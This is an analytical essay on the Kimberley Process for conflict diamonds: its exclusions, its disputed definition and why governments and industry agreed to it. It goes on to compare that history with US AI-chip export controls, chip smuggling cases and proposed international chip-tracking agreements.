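The ban on outsiders started late. ReliefWeb (2003) reported in the scheme's first weeks that it would come fully into force on 1 February. But many governments had not passed the necessary laws or printed secure certificates, so a special meeting in Johannesburg in April gave them until 31 July.

That meeting also set up a Participation Committee to judge applicants, a job governments had declined to give anyone at Interlaken. The committee had seven participants, including Angola, Israel, Russia and the United States, plus one seat for campaigners and one for the industry. Rapaport News' *New List of Kimberley Process Member Countries* (2003) lists the resulting 40 participants, counting the European Community as one. They could keep trading with non-participants until 31 August, and after that only with one another.

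Burkina Faso and Norway had joined at Interlaken, but neither was on the list. The campaigners counted 24 interested countries that had missed the deadline, while IDEX Online's *23 Countries Did Not Make The KPCS List* (2003) counted 23. Norway was admitted the following year, along with Ghana, a diamond producer.

The committee had checked only whether each government had suitable laws and certificates. The campaigners' joint statement, *Kimberley process finally agrees membership list but lack of monitoring undermines credibility* (Amnesty International, 2003), welcomed the list but complained that nobody had checked how governments enforced those laws. The first two exclusions soon showed that this concern was justified.

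### Lebanon and the Republic of the Congo

Lebanon was on the list by mistake, since it had not passed the required legislation. The chair removed it on 1 April 2004, according to the European Commission. The case was easy to decide because it depended only on whether Lebanon had passed the law.

The Republic of the Congo was a harder test because, although it had passed the right regulations, it had long been a well-known outlet for stones smuggled from the DRC. In October 2003 the participants agreed on a voluntary system of peer review, and in May 2004 they sent a team led by South Africa to Brazzaville with the Congolese government's consent.

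*Congo Suspended From World* (Balint-Kurti, 2004), an Associated Press article, reports the team's confidential findings. Congo reported exporting about 5.2 million carats a year, roughly 100 times what the team thought it could produce, and had no recorded imports to explain the difference. It declared its gem-quality stones in Switzerland at an average of 98 cents a carat, when the market price was US$75.90. The team believed officials were trying to avoid taxes and hide revenue, and had sent the stones through Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates because Antwerp's controls were stricter. Both countries were participants and had let the parcels in.

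The chair, Canada, removed the Republic of the Congo from the Kimberley Process on 9 July 2004. A Congolese official called the decision "arbitrary" and accused other members, especially the DRC, of conspiring against his country. The DRC did stand to gain, but Africa Confidential's *Caught out* (2004) put the Republic of the Congo's production at about 50,000 carats a year and its exports at four to five million, a gap that was very hard to explain innocently.

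Global Witness' *Kimberley Process Gets Some Teeth* (2004) praised the decision as an important precedent. It was more than the Security Council had done against Togo or Burkina Faso, and it came less than two months after the team's visit began. The penalty was also simpler to apply, since the other participants only had to stop accepting one country's certificates.

But the Republic of the Congo was a small trader with almost no mines, and had little to offer anyone who might have defended it. Russia remained a member while still withholding its statistics. As Grant points out, the scheme does not specify penalties for breaking its rules, and every member has an effective veto. The Republic of the Congo returned in November 2007 after reforming its controls.

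It is less clear how much smuggling the expulsion stopped. According to the chair's report, the DRC's official exports rose by US$20 million a month as enforcement tightened in the summer of 2004, reaching US$81 million in July. The timing suggests that some stones moved back to legal channels. A 62.5 percent rise in the value of exports in 2003 is weaker evidence, because their weight grew by only about 17 percent. Most of the increase came from a higher value per carat, and the authorities in Kinshasa gave more accurate pricing as one of the reasons.

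The two excluded countries then seem to have traded with each other. Global Witness (2005) found that Lebanese customs had recorded US$156 million of industrial diamonds from the Republic of the Congo in February and March 2005. This was legal because the scheme does not bind non-members. A Lebanese official said that somebody had artificially inflated the value, which is plausible. At the DRC's average export price in 2003, about US$24 a carat, US$156 million would have bought 6.5 million carats, more than the Republic of the Congo had reported exporting in a whole year. Trade between two small non-members was not a serious alternative to the world market, and Lebanon still wanted to rejoin the scheme. The European Commission dates Lebanon's return to 20 September 2005.

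### A definition for rebels only

The scheme's definition of conflict diamonds covers only stones that rebel movements or their allies use to pay for war. Like the UNITA measures, it does not cover a government's own diamonds. If officers on both sides of the Angolan war were selling diamonds privately, as the Panel of Experts heard, only those sold by UNITA officers would count as conflict diamonds.

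The Kimberley Process definition of conflict diamonds comes mostly from the UN General Assembly's *The role of diamonds in fuelling conflict* (2001), the published text of resolution 55/56 of December 2000. In the resolution, these are stones that rebel movements use "to finance their military activities", including attempts to overthrow governments. The negotiators added the rebels' "allies", which could cover a government such as Charles Taylor's in Liberia when it helped rebels next door. But they also narrowed the definition from rebels' military activities in general to conflicts aimed at undermining a legitimate government.

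In 2000, the General Assembly also recognised a "need to address" diamonds from territory under foreign military occupation, presumably with Rwandan and Ugandan troops in the DRC in mind. Governments therefore knew that armies as well as rebels could fund themselves with diamonds, but the scheme's definition leaves out diamonds from occupied territory. Congress likewise found in the Clean Diamond Trade Act that "rebels and state actors" were using diamond money to commit atrocities, yet the act's ban relies on the Kimberley scheme.

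Every parcel needs a certificate, however conflict diamonds are defined. The definition determines which stones a government must keep out of its exports before it issues one, and what other members can object to. If a government's soldiers seize a mine and shoot the diggers, that government can still certify the stones.

### Zimbabwe's Marange fields

That problem became urgent in Zimbabwe, a participant since 2003. In late 2008 its army took over the Marange diamond fields, where thousands of people had been digging without licences. Human Rights Watch reported that soldiers killed more than 200 people and then forced others to dig for them.

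Campaigners wanted the Kimberley Process to suspend Zimbabwe. Zimbabwe's government replied that there were no rebels at Marange, so the stones were not conflict diamonds, and it was right under the Process's definition. The other participants could object only to smuggling and poor controls. They restricted exports from Marange on those grounds, argued about the restrictions for two years, and let the exports resume in November 2011.

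Global Witness gave up its observer status that year, citing the narrow definition and weak enforcement among its reasons. It had accepted the scheme at Interlaken hoping to strengthen the rules from inside.

The Kimberley Process treated the Central African Republic, where armed groups controlled some of the mines, very differently, and put an embargo on its diamonds in 2013. Stones from those mines still reached foreign markets, according to Global Witness, but the rules clearly applied to them.

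### Attempts to change it, from 2019 to New Delhi

IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* recounts several failed attempts to widen the definition of conflict diamonds. In 2019, after a three-year review, the president of the World Diamond Council thought a new definition was very close, but the annual plenary in New Delhi could not agree on one. The issue became more urgent in February 2022, when Russia, one of the largest diamond producers, invaded Ukraine. The president's successor told that year's plenary in Botswana that failure was "not an option", but it did not agree on a new definition either.

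In May 2025 the African Diamond Producers Association, which represents 15 countries, proposed new wording for the definition of conflict diamonds that the industry said had broad support. Talks in Dubai collapsed that November after five days. Western countries wanted the definition to cover armed forces acting for a state. Many African producers objected that this would politicise the Kimberley Process and undermine their sovereignty. Campaigners said vetoes had come from all sides.

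The plenary returned to New Delhi in 2026. On 30 November Ronnie VanderLinden, who now leads the World Diamond Council, told delegates that they didn't need "three more years of back and forth". On 4 December he confirmed that participants had still not agreed on a definition of conflict diamonds, as IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports, and said the industry would ask Ghana, the next chair, to take it up. The campaigners' coalition said that participants could not even agree whether to acknowledge concerns about diamonds financing Russia's war.

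The meeting did adopt four administrative decisions. According to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026), three dealt with the budget and funding of the secretariat the scheme now has, and with what happens when there is no vice-chair. In the fourth, participants chose Armenia as chair for 2028.

### How consensus protects the old wording

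Participants may change the text only by consensus. If they cannot agree, the chair is supposed to hold consultations, but the matter cannot be put to a vote. The scheme now has 60 participants representing 86 countries, and any one of the 60 can block a change.

When a proposal fails, the 2002 wording stays in force, so a government that is content with it can wait. A compromise can fail without being unpopular. In Dubai, some governments thought the new wording went too far, and others evidently thought it did not go far enough. Both groups could accept the old text, though many of them considered it out of date. The participants would need consensus to abandon the consensus rule.

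Governments that want stricter rules can still act outside the scheme. In January 2024, the G7 countries and the EU began restricting Russian diamonds through their own sanctions.

### The case for keeping the definition

The African producers' objection about sovereignty is partly self-interested, since some of their security forces have been accused of abuses. But they also have a fair political concern, because participants would have to judge one another's armies and would probably be quicker to condemn a rival than a friend or a large customer. Under the present wording, participants can usually rely on the Security Council to identify the rebels.

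A narrow definition also suits the governments that have to enforce it. Most governments want to stop rebels from selling diamonds, because the money could be used against them. They have much less reason to report their own soldiers. Even under a broader definition, a certificate from a Zimbabwean ministry would be weak evidence of how the country's army behaved.

The best argument for the old wording is that it keeps the membership large. If a wider definition drove out Russia and several African producers, they would take a big share of the world's diamonds with them, and some buyers would probably follow. Sellers outside the scheme would then lose much less by staying out, as in the invented case with the 3 percent discount. The remaining members might have better rules but less control over the trade.

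This is a stronger argument against expelling Russia than against changing the definition at all. The participants could, for example, cover state forces only where the Security Council had made a finding against them. Russia could veto any finding against itself, so this rule would not affect its own diamonds, but it could apply to a smaller state whose army had seized a diamond field. Keeping the old wording could also mislead shoppers, whose trust the trade needed when it agreed to the scheme and was largely why it agreed, since they are unlikely to know that "conflict-free" does not rule out killings by a government's own soldiers.

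## Judging what brought producers, traders and importers to agree

The delegates who adopted the certification scheme at Interlaken in November 2002 had different reasons for agreeing, and researchers and participants disagree about which mattered most. Bieri (2009) treats the campaign as decisive in *The Quest for Regulating the Global Diamond Trade*, which draws on more than 20 interviews. Kantz's doctoral thesis, *Precious Stones, Black Gold and the Extractive Industries* (2008), gives more weight to changes in the diamond market that made De Beers willing to listen. Wright, who led the British delegation, thinks the parties came together mainly out of mutual interest. In his account, companies feared a consumer backlash, governments worried about a trade worth US$50 billion a year, and campaigners wanted to shape the outcome and raise money for future campaigns.

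### The fear of a boycott

The businesses closest to shoppers mostly acted first, as we would expect if fear of losing those shoppers drove the agreement. De Beers, which had a public image to protect, announced its withdrawal from Angola in October 1999, the month the Fatal Transactions campaign began. Kantz found that polishers, who were furthest from shoppers, resisted change the most, and that many of the countries that joined the talks late had polishing industries. Industry officials also told Bieri that they had feared a repeat of the campaign against fur.

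There is little sign that shoppers stopped buying diamonds. Kantz cites press reports of a sharp drop in sales before Christmas 2000, but also a report from two years later that found consumers largely unaffected. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because companies were acting on what they thought might happen.

The date of the agreement is harder to explain. The wars in Sierra Leone and Angola were both over by November 2002, and Bieri thinks a consumer campaign is unlikely to succeed without a brutal war in the news, so the threat of a boycott should have been fading. It may have lasted because of a Washington Post report in November 2001 that al-Qaeda had profited from Sierra Leone's diamonds. According to Kantz, this alarmed American consumers more than the African wars had, and the diamond industry pressed the US government harder for a strong scheme. By 2002 analysts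 and officials were more cautious about the story, but it still worried the American trade.

### De Beers's business interests

Kantz argues that the campaign only partly explains De Beers's change of policy. In the late 1990s the company hired management consultants to advise on its market strategy, for the first time, and saw that certification could be useful. Tighter controls would reduce the supply of rough diamonds from other sources, which would help De Beers run down its stockpile. A better reputation would help it launch its own brand, the Forevermark. De Beers also hoped that cooperating would ease its antitrust troubles in the United States, its largest market, where it wanted to open shops.

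On this explanation, De Beers should have given up stones of doubtful origin but kept those it could vouch for. That is roughly what it did in Angola, where it had left the open market but was ready to go to court over stones from a known mine. According to the Mail & Guardian's *DE BEERS SEIZES ANGOLAN DIAMONDS* (2000), published three days after the company's new guarantee took effect, De Beers had got the Belgian authorities to seize a shipment of Angolan diamonds in Antwerp. The stones were on their way to a rival, and De Beers said it had a contract to buy the mine's entire output.

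De Beers could have profited from being the first to sell certified diamonds, as Kantz points out, yet it spent much of 2000 urging the rest of the trade to accept certification too, because it had concluded that the reputation of all diamonds was at risk. It therefore wanted more than an advantage over its competitors. De Beers was probably able to give in because of its business review, but it had to act on conflict diamonds in particular because of the campaign. Andrew Bone of De Beers told Espelund that the company's commercial and moral motives could not be separated.

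### Exposure by the UN

Belgium's response is the best evidence that the UN investigation changed what governments did. Campaigners had been attacking its customs controls since the end of 1998 (Misser, 2000, *Belgium's Diamond Imports Questioned*). But the government did not announce new measures until a week before the date on the Fowler Report. It then said it was considering UN observers in the Diamond High Council, according to ReliefWeb. The Mail & Guardian reported that South Africa, where the Panel had found a lot of smuggling, later began introducing new controls on diamond imports.

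Smuggling continued along the routes even after they were exposed. According to JCK's *5% of the world diamond supply is smuggled out of Angola*, UN investigators estimated in October 2001 that diamonds worth more than US$350 million a year were still leaving Angola illegally. UNITA accounted for a quarter to a third of this, or roughly US$90 million to US$120 million. Antwerp and South Africa were still two key points of sale or transit.

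Exposure also can't explain why India and Russia joined, since the Panel had hardly criticised either country's diamond trade. De Beers had started to act before the report came out, and the southern African producers probably had as well. The report seems to have done more to speed up Belgium's response than to bring about the wider agreement.

### The prospect of closed markets

American and European laws came too late to force anyone to agree at Interlaken, though the prospect of them may have helped. Congress never passed Tony Hall's 1999 bill, but De Beers sent the House written proposals for an international solution the following year. Deutsche Welle's *Diamond Scheme Nears Completion Amid Skepticism* reports that in August 2002, three months before Interlaken, the European Commission proposed to admit only certified rough diamonds. By then the industry was no longer fighting legislation.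 Its leaders welcomed a clean diamonds bill in the Senate, according to the World Diamond Council's *Diamond industry calls for Kimberley implementation*.

The threat of losing trade, which came from inside the talks, was more effective. Kantz writes that when delegates began debating whether participants should trade only with one another, other countries rushed to join because they feared losing their place in the supply chain. India threatened to complain to the World Trade Organization if negotiators adopted the rule, which suggests it was taking part to protect its trade.

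Fear of exclusion explains why so many countries joined and helps explain why the rules were so weak. Many latecomers cared little about conflict diamonds, did not want new laws to disrupt their industries, and could use the consensus rule to block stricter monitoring.

### Producers

Botswana, Namibia and South Africa depended on diamonds and had little rebel mining to hide, so they had good reason to act early. They called the first meeting, but Kantz says they remained wary of the talks because a slow or expensive system could also damage their trade.

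South Africa's diamond trade was less clean than its mines. Kantz cites a report that the volume of diamonds passing through the country's bourse doubled between 1997 and 2002, while the country's production stayed the same. The Center for Public Integrity (2002) found that South Africa had never convicted anyone of dealing in conflict diamonds, partly because it was hard to prove where the stones came from. The government probably had a second reason to want international rules, since the next scandal might have involved South African dealers.

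The national income explanation fits Canada less well. Its new mines could have gained customers from a scandal about African diamonds, and Grant and Ian Taylor noted in 2004 that Canadian firms were already trying to build a conflict-free brand. Kantz concludes that business interests do not explain Canada's leading role. The thesis credits Fowler's involvement and Foreign Minister Lloyd Axworthy's "human security" policy, which put the safety of individuals ahead of the security of states. This is mostly convincing, although a boycott of all diamonds would have hurt Canada too.

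### Traders

Most dealers opposed certification, according to Kantz. They sold large volumes at narrow margins, expected the scheme to raise their costs, and were much less exposed to public criticism than De Beers.

They also had reason to fear acting alone. A dealer who demanded proof of origin when other dealers did not would have lost sellers to them, and a city with strict rules could have lost dealers to one with looser rules. The Panel suspected that Belgium had kept its controls loose for this reason. Direct testimony from dealers in Antwerp or Tel Aviv is scarce, so this motive is partly an inference. But it fits the industry's resolution of July 2000, which called for controls in every importing country, and Bone's remark to Espelund that an agreement "must be binding right across the whole industry".

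Accounts differ on how easily De Beers persuaded the dealers. Wright says its dominance was "total", and Bieri quotes Ian Smillie's view that uniting thousands of small firms was hardly a problem once De Beers was willing to engage. Kantz, however, describes a company losing its hold. De Beers was cutting the number of its sightholders, and many traders suspected that it was pursuing its own interests. The Diamond High Council did not trust De Beers to speak for Antwerp, so the two represented the industry separately at the first meetings.

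In June 2000 De Beers's chairman and managing director wrote to diamond bourses around the world, urging them to expel any member caught trading in conflict diamonds. De Beers still needed a more neutral body, the World Diamond Council, to unite the trade. Kantz is probably right about early 2000. Wright joined the talks only that October, when the council already existed, and may not have seen how hard it had been to unite the trade.

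Some people in the trade also seem to have changed their minds about what they owed Africa. Martin Rapaport, who publishes the industry's main price list, wrote in 1999 that Africa's problems were foreign governments' "guilt trip not ours". In 2000, the year he visited Sierra Leone, he wrote that the industry had to take realistic measures to keep illegal diamonds out. Kantz sees this as part of a wider process in which the industry learned to accept some responsibility, and adds in *The Power of Socialization* that the industry in turn changed how the other parties thought.

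Public statements are weak evidence of conviction, because companies had good reason to make them whatever they believed. The industry's later support for monitoring it had resisted is stronger evidence. In 2003 the World Diamond Council helped persuade Israel to accept voluntary reviews, partly by assuring it that the reviews would be good for business. But by then the industry also wanted to protect the scheme's reputation, which Bone later called its "primary safeguard".

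### Importing governments

Britain and the United States had voted for the 1998 ban, and the Panel had shown how little importing countries did to enforce it. The Congressional Research Service wrote in January 2001 that governments were responding to public pressure and the continuing wars.

Kantz and Wright disagree about Britain's motives. Kantz writes that diamond exports were only a small part of the British economy and points to the Labour government's "ethical foreign policy". British troops were also deploying to Sierra Leone in May 2000, as the first Kimberley meeting took place, and ministers needed a way to keep the rebels from recovering. Wright says Britain felt it had a lot at stake because of its diamond industry. Both could be true, since an industry can be a small part of the economy and still strongly influence the officials who deal with it.

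Kantz and Wright also differ about the UN. According to Kantz, Britain at first wanted the Security Council to make certification legally binding, but Russia and China objected and the United States preferred a lighter arrangement. Wright recalls that governments were as keen as anyone to keep the UN from running the negotiations. He may be describing British policy after that plan failed.

Kantz says that the Bush administration disliked multilateral agreements and stayed in the talks mainly to protect American jewellers. It also resisted anything that might be expensive. Importing governments found it easier to support controls that somebody else would carry out. Belgium and the industry wanted African governments to do most of the paperwork, though the European Commission opposed this.

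Officials also knew little about how dealers moved their stones. Grant and Taylor write that separate talks, which began in London in October 2000 and gave companies and campaigners only a small role, quickly lost momentum. Governments needed the industry's help to design a workable system, which gave the industry strong influence over the writing of the rules.

### What would probably have happened otherwise

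The answers here are judgements, since nobody can rerun the 1990s.

Without the sanctions, buying UNITA's diamonds would have remained legal. Global Witness could still have quoted De Beers's annual reports, and the RUF's atrocities would still have shocked people, so a consumer campaign seems likely, and it would probably have led first to a voluntary industry guarantee. Governments would have had no failing ban to strengthen, and Angola would have had less reason to develop the certificate that others copied. The Security Council might still have acted over Sierra Leone in 2000, so a scheme like Kimberley could have followed, but probably some years later.

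The Kimberley meeting would probably have gone ahead without the Fowler Report, but Belgium would have moved more slowly, and UNITA might have found it easier to trade. Fowler warned the Council in March 2000 that cut-rate suppliers would "re-emerge from under the rocks once the spotlight shifted elsewhere", according to the United Nations. Campaigners would have kept some attention on the trade, but they could not have questioned ministers on the Council's behalf.

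The scheme would have been less likely without the campaigns than without any other cause. De Beers would probably still have stopped buying on the open market, but it would have had little reason to push certification on everyone else. Botswana and South Africa would not have had to worry about a boycott. The Security Council would probably have gone on banning diamonds from one country at a time, as it did with Sierra Leone and Liberia. The Fowler Report might also have been weaker, because, as Bieri points out, the UN's investigators had to uncover at least as much as Global Witness already had.

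Bieri goes too far, though, in writing that conflict diamonds could not have fallen from about 15 percent of the trade to less than 1 percent without the campaign and the Kimberley Process. UNITA had lost its main mines, and the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone had ended, before Kimberley certificates existed.

### The conditions that made agreement possible

- Shoppers could easily do without diamonds and could not tell clean ones from others.
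- A few countries and companies dominated the supply. Spar (2006), in *Markets*, writes that eight countries produced most of the world's gem diamonds, and that most of their producers already followed common rules that De Beers had spent a century building up.
- The leading company had its own business reasons for wanting tighter controls and could meet them more easily than its competitors.
- Campaigners and UN investigators published evidence against named companies and governments while the wars were still in the news.
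- Enough of the large markets took part that a country outside the scheme risked losing most of its trade.
- The rules were cheap and loose enough for reluctant governments to accept.

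## Applying the diamond experience to AI chips

The nearest modern equivalent of the UNITA diamond ban is the American export control on AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use in large numbers to train and run advanced AI models. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of the most powerful chips to China. Restricted chips still reached China through third countries, much as UNITA's diamonds had reached buyers, and the US government has repeatedly revised the rules to close the gaps.

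### Chip controls at the end of 2026

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. By February 2026 the US government no longer barred all of its powerful models from China and allowed sales of one, the H200, on conditions. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), exporters had to send the chips through a testing laboratory in the United States, where the government could charge a 25 percent tariff. Other safeguards were supposed to screen out military and blacklisted buyers. The institute doubted that anyone could check this inside China, because chips can change hands after import and shell companies can hide the real customer. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that the Commerce Department approved sales to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links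 to a blacklisted fund. Angola's diamond certificates had a similar weakness, since a genuine document could cover a bad transaction.

Chips are also smuggled outright. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five American prosecutions involving transit points in Southeast Asia and companies that looked legitimate. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving US$2.5 billion of servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet summarising an NBC report. US officials have reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's own precautions (Dent, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, 2026). The total amount smuggled was still unknown after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call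 for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026).

The US government has mostly responded by restricting one export route at a time. In June 2026 the Commerce Department said it had closed a loophole for exports through third countries, and by 1 December it had announced that advanced chips would need a licence to go to five more countries, with an exception for some American-headquartered firms. Similarly, the Security Council banned diamonds from one country at a time.

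The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would instead require exporters to fit advanced chips with a way to check whether anyone had diverted them, wherever they went. The Commerce Department could choose among methods such as inspections, company declarations and signals that reveal a chip's location. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. That version also provides only for "periodic" audits, whereas nuclear inspectors visit at short notice.

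The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course the company could track its chips. In mid-November, senators were considering the act and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

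### Proposals for a chip trading club

The American controls are one country's rules about what its rivals may buy. Some researchers have proposed a system closer to the Kimberley Process. States that accept common rules would trade chips with one another but not with outsiders.

The most detailed version is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The institute, an American group, expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every cognitive task) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. Under the treaty, members of a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. They would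 also keep every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about US$500,000 in 2025) in declared sites open to inspection.

Under Article VI of the draft, an international technical body would track each new AI chip from the factory to its installation. It would normally approve sales between members and refuse sales to anyone else, though it could make exceptions. Even members would find chip-making equipment harder to buy than chips, because a state could join, build factories and then leave. Scher and colleagues expect access to chips to be one reason states would join.

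*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, posted online in July 2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would begin with the United States and its allies. Members would not export large quantities of the best chips to a state until a new international agency had found that it complied with safety rules. The agreement would grow out of existing export controls in stages, starting with a registry of chips and ending with this restriction on exports. Belfield argues that withholding chips would work because they go out of date within a few years, so a state cannot rely on a stockpile. UNITA was able to rely on its caches of diamonds because they kept their value.

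An earlier plan has the trade rule most like Kimberley's. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) suggest that an international body certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies. Certified states could refuse to export chips to uncertified states or to import goods made with those states' AI. After some lead time, a state might have to enforce these restrictions to keep its own certificate, so it could no longer trade with certified states while leaving enforcement to others.

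None of these proposals names the Kimberley Process as a model. Scher and colleagues, like Belfield, borrow mainly from nuclear and chemical arms control and Cold War export controls, while Trager and colleagues borrow mainly from the bodies that set rules for aviation, shipping and money laundering. Nobody else seems to have proposed it as a model for AI chips either, so the comparison below is new, and there may be good reasons why others have not made it. Even for minerals, IPIS's *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer* argues that the scheme does more to conceal problems than to solve them. According to *Kimberley Process stalls again on conflict diamond reform*, IMPACT (formerly Partnership Africa Canada) also considers it a poor model.

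### A target that rival powers can condemn

By 1998 UNITA was easy to condemn because it had lost its foreign patrons and broken two peace agreements. The Security Council banned its diamonds unanimously. The Council will not adopt the American chip controls, because they are aimed mainly at China, which has a veto. The controls are also part of an open rivalry between the two countries. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats publicly pressed President Trump on the controls when he met Xi Jinping in September 2026.

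A club could avoid this problem by condemning an activity instead of a country. Governments did something similar with diamonds when they moved from a ban on UNITA's stones to a rule covering those of any rebel movement. Scher and colleagues define the AI to be prevented as one that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and probably no government would want a rival to build that. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it can be built safely.

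The Security Council's members gave up almost nothing by condemning UNITA, whereas the United States and China would give up a great deal by banning large training runs. Many AI companies also say they want to build systems better than people at everything. Everyone could see what UNITA had done, but two governments could agree that superintelligence would be a catastrophe and still disagree about whether next year's training run would come close to producing it. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not yet exist.

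The parallel is probably weakest on membership. The Kimberley Process included all five permanent members of the Security Council from the start. American allies could start a club without China, which Belfield thinks is more likely, but that would be an extension of the export controls.

### Who could name the violators

The Fowler Report may be easier to repeat than the sanctions that came before it. Prosecutors, journalists and researchers are already tracing chips. CBS News found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced Nvidia chips, and that some had then leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according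 to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The Panel of Experts had no comparable data on diamonds. If an American smuggling case goes to trial, the defence can also question the witnesses, which nobody accused of helping UNITA could do.

Beijing can dismiss findings by American prosecutors and an American television network as the work of a rival. The Panel's mixed membership gave it some protection against that accusation, but either China or the United States could veto the creation of a UN panel on chips.

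The draft treaty would create an international technical body that could do the job, but an Executive Council would have to approve surprise inspections. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and act by consensus. As Article III is worded, either could apparently block an inspection of itself, much as a Kimberley participant could refuse a review. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by letting each country keep gathering its own intelligence. That would reassure those two more than anyone else, since intelligence services rarely show their evidence and gave Möllander very little.

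A standard of proof for chips could keep the Panel's demand for several independent sources and fix some of the faults in the Panel's method. Investigators should name a company only if they have a physical or documentary trace, such as a serial number read on site that matches a sales record, and at least one other independent witness or document. To name a government, they should also show that officials knew. Any company or government accused should see the relevant paragraphs before publication and have time to respond. Investigators should insist on serial numbers, which the Panel neglected to record for weapons.

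With that rule, a mixed group of investigators could probably produce a better-documented report than Fowler's. But it is unclear whether anyone would act on it, since no government ever faced secondary sanctions for helping UNITA.

### What could replace the jewellery buyer

The buyers of AI chips are cloud companies, AI developers and governments, rather than consumers shopping for engagement rings. Most of them want as many chips as they can get, and news of smuggling does not put them off. A scandal also spreads less easily from one chip maker to another, because customers can easily tell an Nvidia chip from one made by its competitor AMD, whereas shoppers could not tell Botswana's diamonds from the RUF's.

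Besides shame, however, De Beers faced antitrust problems in the United States, which it hoped to ease by cooperating. Nvidia depends on Washington much more directly, because it needs export licences. Prosecutions and hostile hearings in Congress could therefore partly replace the pressure that came from fashion editors and church networks in 1999, at least for American companies.

As a substitute for conscientious foreign buyers, Trager and colleagues propose that certified states refuse goods made with uncertified AI. A manufacturer who wanted to export would then have a commercial reason to care where its AI came from. But customs officers would have the same trouble as with polished diamonds, because they could not tell from a car or a drug which AI model helped to design it. The import rule would work best for AI services that a company sells under its own name, and badly for almost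 everything else.

The minerals campaign group IMPACT notes that sectors other than diamonds have moved towards making companies responsible for checking their own supply chains, instead of relying on government certificates. For chips, this would mean holding the chipmaker or cloud company liable when it ignores obvious warning signs about a customer.

AI chips have no real equivalent of the jewellery buyer, so a chip club would need laws much earlier than the diamond club did. In 1999, campaigners with very little money persuaded the largest diamond company to change its practices before any parliament had acted, but it would be unwise to plan on that happening again.

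### Chip makers compared with De Beers and Antwerp

De Beers and Antwerp each handled most of the world's rough diamonds, but chip production is even more concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start a registry.

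Chips are also much easier to control at the source than diamonds were, because nobody can make them the way a *garimpeiro* digs up diamonds with a shovel. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out how hard it would be to build a secret factory for untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art. Diamond certificates recorded what officials believed about stones that had already been dug up, whereas inspectors at a chip factory could count the chips as they came off the line.

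After the first sale, AI chips are harder to track than rough diamonds were. Most rough diamonds went back through Antwerp or London to be sorted, which gave officials a second chance to inspect them. AI chips go from the factory to server assemblers and then to data centres, and a resold server need not pass through any central market. Nvidia could cut off a customer who resells to forbidden buyers, as De Beers threatened to do with its sightholders, but it would first have to detect the resale.

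The concentration may not last, either. According to Mills, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI servers fell from roughly 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2025, while Chinese makers reached 41 percent. A large country without foreign chips can pay its own engineers to design some, whereas a country shut out of the Kimberley Process cannot create diamond deposits. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

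This matters for membership as well as enforcement. Like the diamond producer in the earlier example, a state loses little by staying outside the club if there are good sellers outside too. Including China would bring nearly all the world's advanced chip production into the club, while excluding it would give the most capable producer outside the club a reason to supply other non-members.

### Serial numbers and remote use

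Unlike a rough diamond, a chip can carry an identity. Belgian inspectors had no such identifier to help them tell a Zambian stone from an Angolan one. Chip makers could give each chip a unique number, and a registry could record every owner from the factory to the scrapyard. A chip could also help to prove its location. A trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer shows that the chip is near the server.

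The method depends on a secret key inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, so chips would probably need better protection against tampering. As a low-tech alternative, they propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and leave cameras behind. This could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in.

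But unlike a diamond, a chip can be used without being shipped to the customer. A company in an excluded country can rent a thousand chips in a member state and use them over the internet, and the registry entry stays accurate because no chip has moved. Under the draft treaty, these chips would at least be monitored for forbidden training, and Scher and colleagues say members could ban outsiders from renting them if necessary. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the draft treaty deals with outsiders' access to the cloud.

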